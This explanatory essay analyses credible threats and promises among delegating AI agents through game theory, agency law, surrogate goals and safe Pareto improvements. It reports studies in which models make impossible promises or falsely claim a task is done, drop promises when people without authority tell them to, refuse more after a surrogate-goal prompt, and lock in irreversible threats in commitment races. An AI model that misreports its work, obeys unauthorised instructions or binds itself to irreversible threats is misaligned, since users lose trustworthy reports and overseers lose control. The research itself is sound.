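A threat can also pass through a chain. Suppose the supplier's negotiating agent can't end the buyer's service itself, so it sends the order to an agent that manages contracts, which sends it to one that manages accounts, and so on down to the agent that controls access. Each of these agents stops the order with probability 0.1, independently of the others, because it misreads the order or finds it suspicious. With *n* such agents, the supplier's agents carry out the threat with probability 0.9ⁿ.

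| Links | Probability of a cut-off | Buyer's average payoff from refusing | Buyer's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.50 | Accept and get 2 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.95 | Accept |
| 3 | 73% | 1.36 | Accept |
| 4 | 66% | 1.72 | Accept |
| 5 | 59% | 2.05 | Refuse |

The buyer gives in if the probability of a cut-off is above 3/5, so the threat works with four links but fails with five. For it to work with ten, each link would have to stop the order less than 5 percent of the time. A promise that depends on every link weakens in much the same way as links are added. If each link does its part with probability 0.9, the client should pay when there are five links, which give a 59 percent chance of delivery, but not when there are six, which give 53 percent.

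The result changes if the links don't fail independently. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents built on the same few models may fail together. If all the supplier's agents run the same model and either all pass the order on or all stop it, the probability of a cut-off stays at 90 percent however long the chain is. The buyer should then give in.

The supplier can also require approval from only some of the agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation that is valid only if a set number of a group's members approve. If three agents each independently approve a cut-off with probability 0.9, all three approve 73 percent of the time, but at least two approve 97 percent of the time.

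This calculation assumes that the 10 percent comes from accidents or caution. If one of the agents belongs to a reseller that earns a commission as long as the service runs, and the agent can block the order without penalty, it will do so every time. The threat then isn't credible, however reliable the other agents are.

Tomašev and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which agents pass on harmful instructions without thinking. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a human. Such checks would also weaken threats. If each link stopped the order 20 percent of the time, the order would get through two links 64 percent of the time, which is enough for the threat to work, but three links only 51 percent of the time, which is not. The threat is also empty if even one link has to consult the supplier after the refusal.

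### Promises that an agent cannot keep

An agent may break a promise because it gains nothing by keeping it, because it is unable to keep it, or because nobody has settled who may make or cancel such promises. Deposits and escrow change an agent's incentives, but they can't give it an ability it lacks, and they don't deter an agent that wrongly believes it can deliver. In the two-player game with a deposit of 3, such a provider takes the job and the client loses 4, while escrow would at least return the client's money.

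*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models make promises of this kind. If a user asks for a reminder tomorrow, a chatbot may offer to send one but have no way to run again until the user writes. Tang and colleagues gave 293 such requests to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and varied which tools the models had. They counted three kinds of failure: promising something the system couldn't do, promising something it could do but not making the necessary tool call, and claiming to have done something it hadn't.

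| Tools available | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, with a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same, with a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| The same, with a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

With no tools, 37.2 percent of responses contained an impossible promise, and another 8.7 percent contained a false claim that the job was done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4 percent of responses and never made a false claim. It usually said that it couldn't do what the user asked.

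The exact rates are uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the answers, including its own, and overcounted failures relative to human annotators. Allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put the open models' rate at 31.5 percent or more. They also wrote about half of the requests from templates, and these led to failures more often (51.7 percent) than requests from real voice-assistant commands (26.2 percent).

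Telling the open models what their system could and couldn't do lowered the failure rate from 45.9 to 25.0 percent when they had no tools. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, because part of the problem there was that they promised a reminder and didn't set one. Strict instructions to call the tool or decline helped a little with the scheduler, but the models then refused 8.8 percentage points more of the requests they could have met. Having the model rewrite any reply that failed an automatic check worked better, cutting failures with the scheduler by 12.5 points and adding only 0.8 points of needless refusals.

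Empty promises about what someone else will do matter especially in a chain. An assistant makes one when it says that a colleague will call back but has no way to ask a colleague to call. An orchestrator does the same when it promises a client work from a sub-agent it hasn't hired. The general-purpose assistants rarely made such promises, even though about one request in six asked for a callback or for help from a human.

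An orchestrator can also promise more money than it has. If it has a budget of 4 and promises two sub-agents 3 each, it can't pay both. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) deals with this problem and cites an earlier system, EpochX, which locks part of a budget when an agent delegates a task and later settles the account.

### Who may cancel a promise?

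A promise normally ends when the agent keeps it or when the person it is owed to releases the agent. An agent that serves several people has to work out who that person is. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. In a typical episode, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final, and someone later tells it not to bother. Under the rule they adopt, only Alice, someone she has named, or someone authorised by company policy can release the assistant from its promise. Being Alice's colleague or manager does not by itself give someone that authority.

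Six models played 1,440 episodes each. The rates below come from the 1,080 used for testing, in the version without a company policy.

| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Carries out a promise after a valid cancellation | Drops a promise after an invalid one, without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 53% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% | 61% |
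| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Llama mostly forgot its promises. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acknowledged a valid cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few messages later. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped promises too easily, doing so in 89 and 83 percent of runs, respectively, when a colleague directly told them to. GPT-6.1 Sol's average in the table is lower because it usually checked with Alice when the colleague only hinted or the message came from a bot.

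A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel largely fixed this for the two stronger models, but the smaller ones kept acting on cancelled promises. A written record of each promise and whether it still stood helped them. When Qwen3.5-9B kept such a record itself, it carried out 6 percent of cancelled promises instead of 67 percent. Without the policy, though, it recorded invalid cancellations as valid and dropped far more promises after people with no right to cancel them tried to do so. GPT-6 Luna needed both the policy and the record, which together raised its share of fully correct runs to 83 percent, from 49 percent with the policy alone.

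In our chain, the sub-agent owes its work to the orchestrator, so by this rule a client that changes its mind has to tell the orchestrator. If the client could cancel without charge after the sub-agent had finished, the client would get its 4 back and the sub-agent would lose 2. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want contracts to compensate the agent for a cancelled task.

Unlike a promise, a threat has nobody outside the supplier to insist on it, because the buyer would be glad to see it dropped. Wei and colleagues didn't test threats, but if an agent gave up a cut-off as readily as GPT-6.1 Sol gave up a booking, the buyer would only need one sympathetic employee at the supplier to tell the agent to leave the service on. As we saw with overrides, the threat fails if the buyer thinks the probability of this is above 0.4.

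### Who may make one, and who pays if it fails?

Under the common law, an agent binds its principal if it acts within its actual or apparent authority, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Actual authority covers what the principal has allowed the agent to do. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), this includes whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. Apparent authority is the authority that the principal's conduct leads others to believe the agent has.

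Suppose the orchestrator hires the sub-agent in the client's name, and a court would hold the client to the deal. The sub-agent now works, because it can collect its 3 from the client if the orchestrator doesn't pay. The orchestrator keeps the 4 it received from the client, so the client pays 7 in total for a job worth 7 and gains nothing. The payoffs are (0, 4, 1).

A client can protect itself by limiting what its agents may promise and making the limits visible. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) represents delegation as a digital credential that expires at a set time unless the owner revokes it earlier. In the scheme of *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a sub-agent started outside the approved system has no credential, and other agents in the scheme refuse to deal with it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that recent proposals agree on keeping a record of the whole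 chain and narrowing the authority at each step, but cautions that they come from a few early sources. Revocation should apply only to new promises. If it also cancelled old ones, a provider could take the client's 4 and then revoke its agent's credential.

If the orchestrator hires the sub-agent in its own name, each party can hold only its direct partner liable. The client claims against the orchestrator and the orchestrator against the sub-agent, as Tomašev and colleagues set out. The sub-agent can sue the orchestrator for its 3, but if it wins three cases out of four, the orchestrator expects to lose only 2.25 by not paying. To make the orchestrator pay, the court would have to add more than 1 in costs or penalties to each award. Suing must also be cheap enough for the sub-agent's threat to be credible.

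An AI agent can't have legal duties, so the law has to place them on a person or firm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that responsibility fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. For example, the firm that supplies an agent would be responsible for actions beyond the agent's authority, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions.

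Tomašev and colleagues suggest placing "liability firebreaks" in long chains, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Accepting liability would protect the client, but our orchestrator could afford it only for short chains. Suppose it has to refund the 4 and make up the client's lost gain of 3 whenever the chain below it fails. It earns 1 if the chain succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so it needs a success rate above 75 percent. If each link succeeds 90 percent of the time, a chain of two links succeeds 81 percent of the time and a chain of three succeeds 73 percent of the time, so the orchestrator could insure two links but would need a higher payment from the client to insure three.

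## What goes wrong when threats can be made fully credible?

Deposits and automatic actions help a provider keep its promise, which also benefits the client. A supplier can use the same tools to force through a price rise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, therefore calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use".

The survey's ransomware example shows why the two uses are hard to separate. A hacker has encrypted a victim's data and wants money for the key. If the data are worth 10 to the victim and the ransom is 6, the victim should pay only if it thinks the chance of getting the data back is above 60 percent. A program that released the key on payment would remove that doubt. The hacker lacks a credible promise, so a rule that let agents bind themselves to promises but not to threats wouldn't stop this kind of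 extortion.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes a similar point about AI systems that can verify each other's code. This could help them avoid conflict, but it could also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. (The center, CLR for short, does research on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems.)

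### When both sides bind themselves

So far, only the supplier in the cut-off game has been able to bind itself. We now add a first stage in which the supplier can bind itself to cut off the service after a refusal, and the buyer can bind itself to refuse. The buyer's payoff is listed first.

| | Supplier stays free | Supplier binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer stays free** | 5, 2 | 2, 5 |
| **Buyer binds itself** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

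If only the supplier binds itself, the buyer gives in. If only the buyer binds itself, the supplier continues the service at the old price, as it would have done anyway. If both do, the buyer refuses and the supplier cuts off the service, and neither can stop it.

The first side to commit in view of the other gets 5. If the supplier commits first, the buyer would get 0 by committing too and 2 by staying free, so it stays free. The supplier faces the same payoffs if the buyer commits first. The buyer commits purely to defend itself, because it would get 5 without committing if the supplier couldn't commit.

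A commitment that the other side doesn't see has no such effect. If the supplier never learns that the buyer has bound itself, the buyer gets 5 from an uncommitted supplier whether or not it binds itself, but binding itself lowers its payoff from 2 to 0 against a committed one. Problems arise when commitments become visible only after a delay. Suppose the delay is a day, and the buyer expects the supplier to bind itself sooner or later. The buyer gets 2 if it waits. If it binds itself today, it gets 5, or 0 if the supplier also binds itself today. It should therefore bind itself if it thinks the chance of the supplier doing so today is below 60 percent. The supplier has the same payoffs and therefore the same threshold.

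In one equilibrium of this race, each side binds itself with probability 0.6 on every day that begins with both still free. Both bind themselves on 36 percent of those days, only one does on 48 percent, and neither does on 16 percent, in which case the race continues. The race ends in a clash three times out of seven (0.36/0.84), and each side averages 2. If neither could bind itself, the supplier would get 2 and the buyer 5, so the race leaves the supplier no better off and the buyer 3 worse off. There are also equilibria in which one side binds itself at once and the other never tries, but the game doesn't determine which side does so.

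Promises don't prevent such clashes, because the parties also have to agree on a price. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (CLR, 2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something before either can verify what the other has done. In the advance-payment game, the surplus is 5, so each side would demand 3. The client gets 3 at a price of 4, and the provider gets 3 at a price of 5. If both lock in these demands, they lose the whole surplus because their prices differ by 1.

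An obvious remedy is an escape clause, under which the supplier could bind itself to cut off any buyer that refuses, unless that buyer has bound itself to refuse. But then every buyer would bind itself to refuse, and the supplier would be back to 2. DiGiovanni notes that AI systems might reason this way and so stick to commitments without exceptions. A waiting period, during which each side sees the other's commitment and can still withdraw its own, would prevent some accidental clashes, but each side might hold out in the hope that the other withdraws.

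### Why clever agents might commit too early

Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem in his essay *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent threatens anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and it gives in to credible threats itself unless its reputation matters more. It therefore gains by making its commitments before others make theirs. The order depends on how much each side has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not necessarily on clock time.

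Thinking carefully takes time, so the pressure to commit early pushes AI systems to commit before they have thought through the consequences. Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them but use different formulas for what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they fight an all-out war.

Something similar could happen in the cut-off game. The buyer's agent might regard the old price as fair and bind itself to resist any increase. The supplier's agent might regard an equal split of the total of 7 as fair and bind itself to cut off anyone who refuses it. Each commitment looks like sensible protection against exploitation, but together they produce (0, 0).

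Kokotajlo's critics reply that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, and that any system clever enough to be dangerous would see the disaster coming. He answers that people can't easily make irrevocable commitments, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. Seeing the danger doesn't remove the incentive either, because, as in the centipede game, each side gains by acting first even though both would gain if each learned more before acting. He was not certain that the problem would prove serious. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict but considers the usual arguments for this overconfident.

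A commitment can also cause harm when only one side has made one, because it may be triggered by mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one. Perimeter made retaliation more credible because people would have had little chance to stop the launch, but this also made a false alarm more dangerous. By contrast, the models in Payne's crisis simulation could back down after making a threat.

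*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends keeping humans in control where the stakes are high and restricting which commitments agents may make. However, people who can override a system won't always do so. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

### Does a policy of never giving in remove the threat?

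As with the spending limit described earlier, a supplier that knows a buyer will never give in has no reason to commit to a threat against that buyer. The buyer keeps the old price and is never cut off, so its policy appears to have no downside.

This works if the supplier learns the buyer's policy before it commits. But the supplier may have already bound itself, expecting the buyer to yield. Suppose it must decide before it knows which kind of buyer it will meet, and a share *r* of buyers never give in. Binding itself earns 5(1 − *r*) on average and staying free earns 2, so the supplier binds itself if *r* is below 60 percent.

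| Share of buyers that never give in | Supplier | Buyer that never gives in gets | Buyer that gives in gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 60%** | Binds itself | 0 | 2 |
| **Above 60%** | Stays free | 5 | 5 |

While such buyers are in the minority, each loses 2 by refusing and deters no one. Once they are common enough, every buyer benefits, including those that would have given in. A buyer would therefore like others to adopt the policy but has little reason to go first, unless suppliers can tell which buyers have adopted it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the related point that states that refuse to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives now for a reputation that saves more later.

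The supplier can also reason as the buyer does and adopt a policy of binding itself whatever it learns about the buyer, hoping that buyers who know this will stop refusing. Each side wants to fix its own policy and have the other adapt to it, so the race starts again with policies instead of single commitments. As we saw, functional decision theory doesn't yet settle whose policy should be fixed.

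A buyer that refuses every demand would also lose its service whenever a supplier's warning about higher costs was true. But if the buyer makes an exception for such warnings, a supplier with ordinary costs has a reason to disguise its threat as a warning.

### Aiming the threat at something harmless

Surrogate goals are meant to reduce the damage from threats without making anyone better at resisting them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares a surrogate goal to a honeypot, a decoy for attackers.

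In the cut-off game, it would work as follows:

1. The buyer's firm picks an event that does it no harm but costs the supplier as much as a cut-off. For example, the supplier could continue the service at the old price and burn 2 of its own money.
2. The firm makes its agent care about preventing this event exactly as much as it cares about keeping the service.
3. It proves to the supplier that the agent really has this goal.
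4. The supplier binds itself to burn the money after a refusal instead of cutting off the service.
5. The buyer's agent responds as it would have responded to the threat of a cut-off.

| | Buyer's firm gets | Supplier gets | Buyer's agent values it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer accepts** | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| **Buyer refuses, supplier cuts off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Buyer refuses, supplier burns 2** | 5 | 0 | 0 |

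If the agent gives in, nothing has changed. If it refuses because the two sides have misjudged each other, the firm keeps its service and the supplier loses no more than it would have anyway. In the race described above, three in seven contests end in a clash. If both sides bind themselves as often as before, the supplier still averages 2, but the buyer's average rises from 2 to about 4.1 (2 + 5 × 3/7).

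The supplier is indifferent between the two threats, so it needs a small reason to switch. The firm could provide one by making its agent care slightly more about the burning than about the service. The supplier would then get the same concession by threatening to burn only 1.9, and would have 0.1 left after a refusal.

Surrogate goals don't protect the buyer from extortion. The agent gives in as often as before, and each time the firm ends up with 2 instead of 5.

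### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the players' representatives would have played, so nobody has to predict who would have won.

In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a representative. Each representative can demand the desert or refrain, and can send either an army or only a political leader. If only one side sends an army, it can invade, so by default both send armies. If both demand the desert, they go to war.

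The two countries can do better by telling their representatives to send only leaders, and to regard a clash between leaders as being as bad as a war:

| | Both demand | One demands, one refrains | Both refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Armies** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Leaders, as the representatives value it** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Leaders, real payoffs** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only change is that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. For instance, if each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's only symmetric equilibrium, a clash happens one time in 16 and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

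Formally, let Π(*G*) be the outcome when the representatives play the game *G*. A new game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every player *i*, with certainty,

where *u*ᵢ is the real payoff of player *i*, not the one its representative has been told to maximise. To prove that the improvement for the two countries is safe, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. Representatives never choose an action that is worse than another one whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. They also play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

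Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other's. Otherwise one country could get a payoff of 5 by sending its army against a neighbour that had left its army at home. A surrogate goal is a one-sided version of this arrangement, in which only the threatened party changes its agent.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, replace the original game with one in which the players choose among meaningless tokens, having committed in advance to what each combination will mean. The players may also burn money, pay each other or sell a contract to an outsider. These additions, especially payments between the players, made safe Pareto improvements much more frequent in randomly generated games.

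The race to commit in the cut-off game shows why an outsider can be necessary. The outcomes (5, 2) and (2, 5) each use up all 7, so a payment between the two firms would help one only at the other's expense. To keep the contest the same, any change to a firm's payoffs must apply the same linear rule to all of that firm's payoffs, and a rule that leaves 2 and 5 unchanged also leaves 0 unchanged.

An investor could add money from outside. Suppose that after a clash the service continues, each firm keeps 1.5, and the investor receives the other 4. When there is no clash, the investor pays each firm 1.5. If the firms clash three times in seven, the investor breaks even, since 4 × 3/7 equals 3 × 4/7. Both firms now get 1.5 more in every outcome, so neither has a reason to change its behavior, and together they average the full 7. But the investor has to trust them, because if they secretly agreed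 never to clash, they would collect 3 from it each time.

### Bargaining strength must not change

A surrogate goal has to be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the buyer's agent gives in to the threat of a cut-off 80 percent of the time, which earns the supplier 4 on average.

| Agent gives in to the threat of burning | Supplier gets from that threat | Threat the supplier prefers | Buyer's firm gets |
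|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 3.5 | Cut-off | 1.6 |
| **80%** | 4.0 | Either | 1.6 or 2.6 |
| **90%** | 4.5 | Burning | 2.3 |

If the agent takes the burning less seriously than the cut-off, the supplier threatens the cut-off and the surrogate goal achieves nothing. If the agent takes the burning more seriously, it gives in more often than it needs to and may even attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. A supplier that expected the agent to give in to a cut-off threat only 35 percent of the time would average 1.75 by binding itself to that threat, so it wouldn't make the threat, and the buyer would get 5. If the agent gave in to the threat of burning 45 percent of the time, the supplier would average 2.25 by making that threat, so it would make it, and the buyer's average would fall to 3.65.

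*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) analyses the effect on the size of the concession with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If *T* is what the threat would cost the target, *C* what it would cost the threatener and α how credible it is, the target pays

*R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2.

For a fully credible cut-off, *T* is 5 and *C* is 2, so the buyer pays 1.5. If a surrogate threat cost the supplier only 1, the buyer would pay 2. Making the surrogate cheaper to get the supplier to use it therefore also raises what the buyer pays. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the threatener, so the right balance is hard to find.

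A more basic difficulty is that people take greater risks when they are insured. Once a clash no longer harms the buyer's firm, the firm has a reason to choose an agent that is bound to refuse. A supplier that foresees this will ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the service itself. The supplier will accept the surrogate goal only if it has reason to think the buyer's agent will bargain no harder than before.

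DiGiovanni distinguishes two definitions of this. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined the arrangement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. An agent that always asks for 60 percent passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50 percent had it known that a clash would be damaging. Researchers haven't agreed whether the second test is necessary.

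### Objections and replies

Even if everyone gains from a safe improvement, a player may have a better option. The buyer's firm could get 5 by binding its agent to refuse, provided the supplier saw this in time, so it isn't obvious why the firm should adopt a surrogate goal instead. Oesterheld himself has raised this problem. The proof shows only that the safe improvement beats one particular default, not every other instruction the players could give.

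*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) responds by looking for ways to improve on whatever the players would have done. Each player submits a program that bargains as the player would have anyway. If the programs end up in conflict, they switch to a less harmful outcome, provided both have proposed it. For example, if one program demanded half of a resource and the other demanded 80 percent and threatened to set off a doomsday device, they would still fight over the resource, but without using the device.

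The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and this brings back the original bargaining problem. In the 2024 paper, each program proposes a set of outcomes instead of a single one. Under certain assumptions, each side then gets at least as much as it would by conceding completely. In the cut-off game, each side would get at least 2 after a clash instead of 0. If neither side offers the other more than 2, neither gains by provoking a clash instead of giving in.

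However, it also loses nothing by provoking one. A supplier with this safety net gets 5 or 2 by binding itself and 2 by staying free, so it might as well bind itself every time. The result therefore assumes that neither side expects the other to bargain harder because of the safety net. According to DiGiovanni, a player can justify this belief by offering the safety net only to opponents that don't bargain harder, but the published version offers it unconditionally and needs repair.

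Another objection is that the players have to verify how the other side would have behaved in a situation that never arises. A buyer's firm can prove what its agent's current instructions are, but it is harder to prove that knowing about surrogate goals didn't lead it to choose a tougher agent. DiGiovanni suggests that it might be enough to hand all the bargaining to an agent with the surrogate goal, because the supplier would then only have to verify the goal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores improvements based on commitments that others can check afterwards.

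Sceptics also ask why people don't already do this if it works. DiGiovanni mentions two possible precedents, though he says there are important differences. One is settling a battle by single combat. The other is counting coup, in which warriors proved their courage by touching an enemy without killing him.

### A test with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tests whether language models can be given a surrogate goal. It uses 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person the model acts for. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending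 the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers compared three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the goal and gave examples of which threats it covered. The second was fine-tuning, in which they trained a model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered real ones. The third, called scaffolding, used a program that made three separate requests to the model:

1. Decide whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
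2. If it does, rewrite it as the corresponding real threat.
3. Respond to the rewritten version, with no mention of surrogate goals.

The separation matters because a model with information that a threat is harmless may be less likely to give in. A fourth method added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

The aim was for the model, with the surrogate goal in place, to give in to surrogate threats as often as it had originally given in to real ones, however often that was. For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers to estimate the probability that the model gave in. They then calculated the average squared difference between the two probabilities. A value of 0.001 would mean that they differed by about three percentage points.

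| Method | Match with responses to real threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn but nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt** | Much worse than the others | A bit over 5% with step-by-step reasoning, over 10% without |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9% |
| **Three steps** | Close second | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios, which tested whether the model would start protecting money from fire in general. Oesterheld and colleagues worried, for instance, that an agent might campaign against artists who burn banknotes. The three-step method did best because it changes the model's behaviour only when it detects a surrogate threat. The simple prompt also changed how models responded to real threats, and it made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests, mainly because the model refused more questions. Fine-tuning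 and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in these tests.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. With that model, the three-step method produced valid answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model often refused to rewrite the threat. The starting behaviour was also partly artificial, because the researchers changed the prompt to get more varied and sensible responses. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, which would have left little for a surrogate goal to reproduce.

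Small errors can change which threat the supplier prefers. If the buyer's agent gives in to a cut-off threat 80 percent of the time but to a burning threat only 77 percent of the time, the supplier prefers the cut-off. To offset that difference, the amount the supplier must burn would need to fall from 2 to about 1.35. The experiment didn't include a threatener, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening it.

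### What remains untested

CLR's agenda mostly lists work still to be done. CLR plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they can recognise a safe Pareto improvement or propose one where it would clearly help. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that the models he has tried are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

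The published theory also assumes that both sides commit without seeing the other's commitment. In the race to commit, one side may see the other's commitment before making its own, or try to influence the other's by announcing its own. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds without this assumption, but that this needs checking.

Oesterheld and colleagues note further limits of their scenarios, in which the model could only give in or refuse and each surrogate threat had an obvious real counterpart. A business threatened with negative advertising might instead run a positive campaign of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response would be to a surrogate threat to burn money. A real threat may also affect a third party that the surrogate would not.

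Developers might also rule out these methods before anyone knows whether they work. A company might, for good safety reasons, forbid its AI system to change its goals without human approval. DiGiovanni notes that the system then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach a human, and suggests a narrow exception for that case.

The order of decisions may also matter. If the buyer's firm adopts the surrogate goal first, its agent already cares about the burning when it decides how hard to bargain. If the firm first binds its agent to refuse and adds the goal later, the agent will refuse no matter what the supplier threatens to burn, so the supplier has no reason to direct its threat at the surrogate goal.
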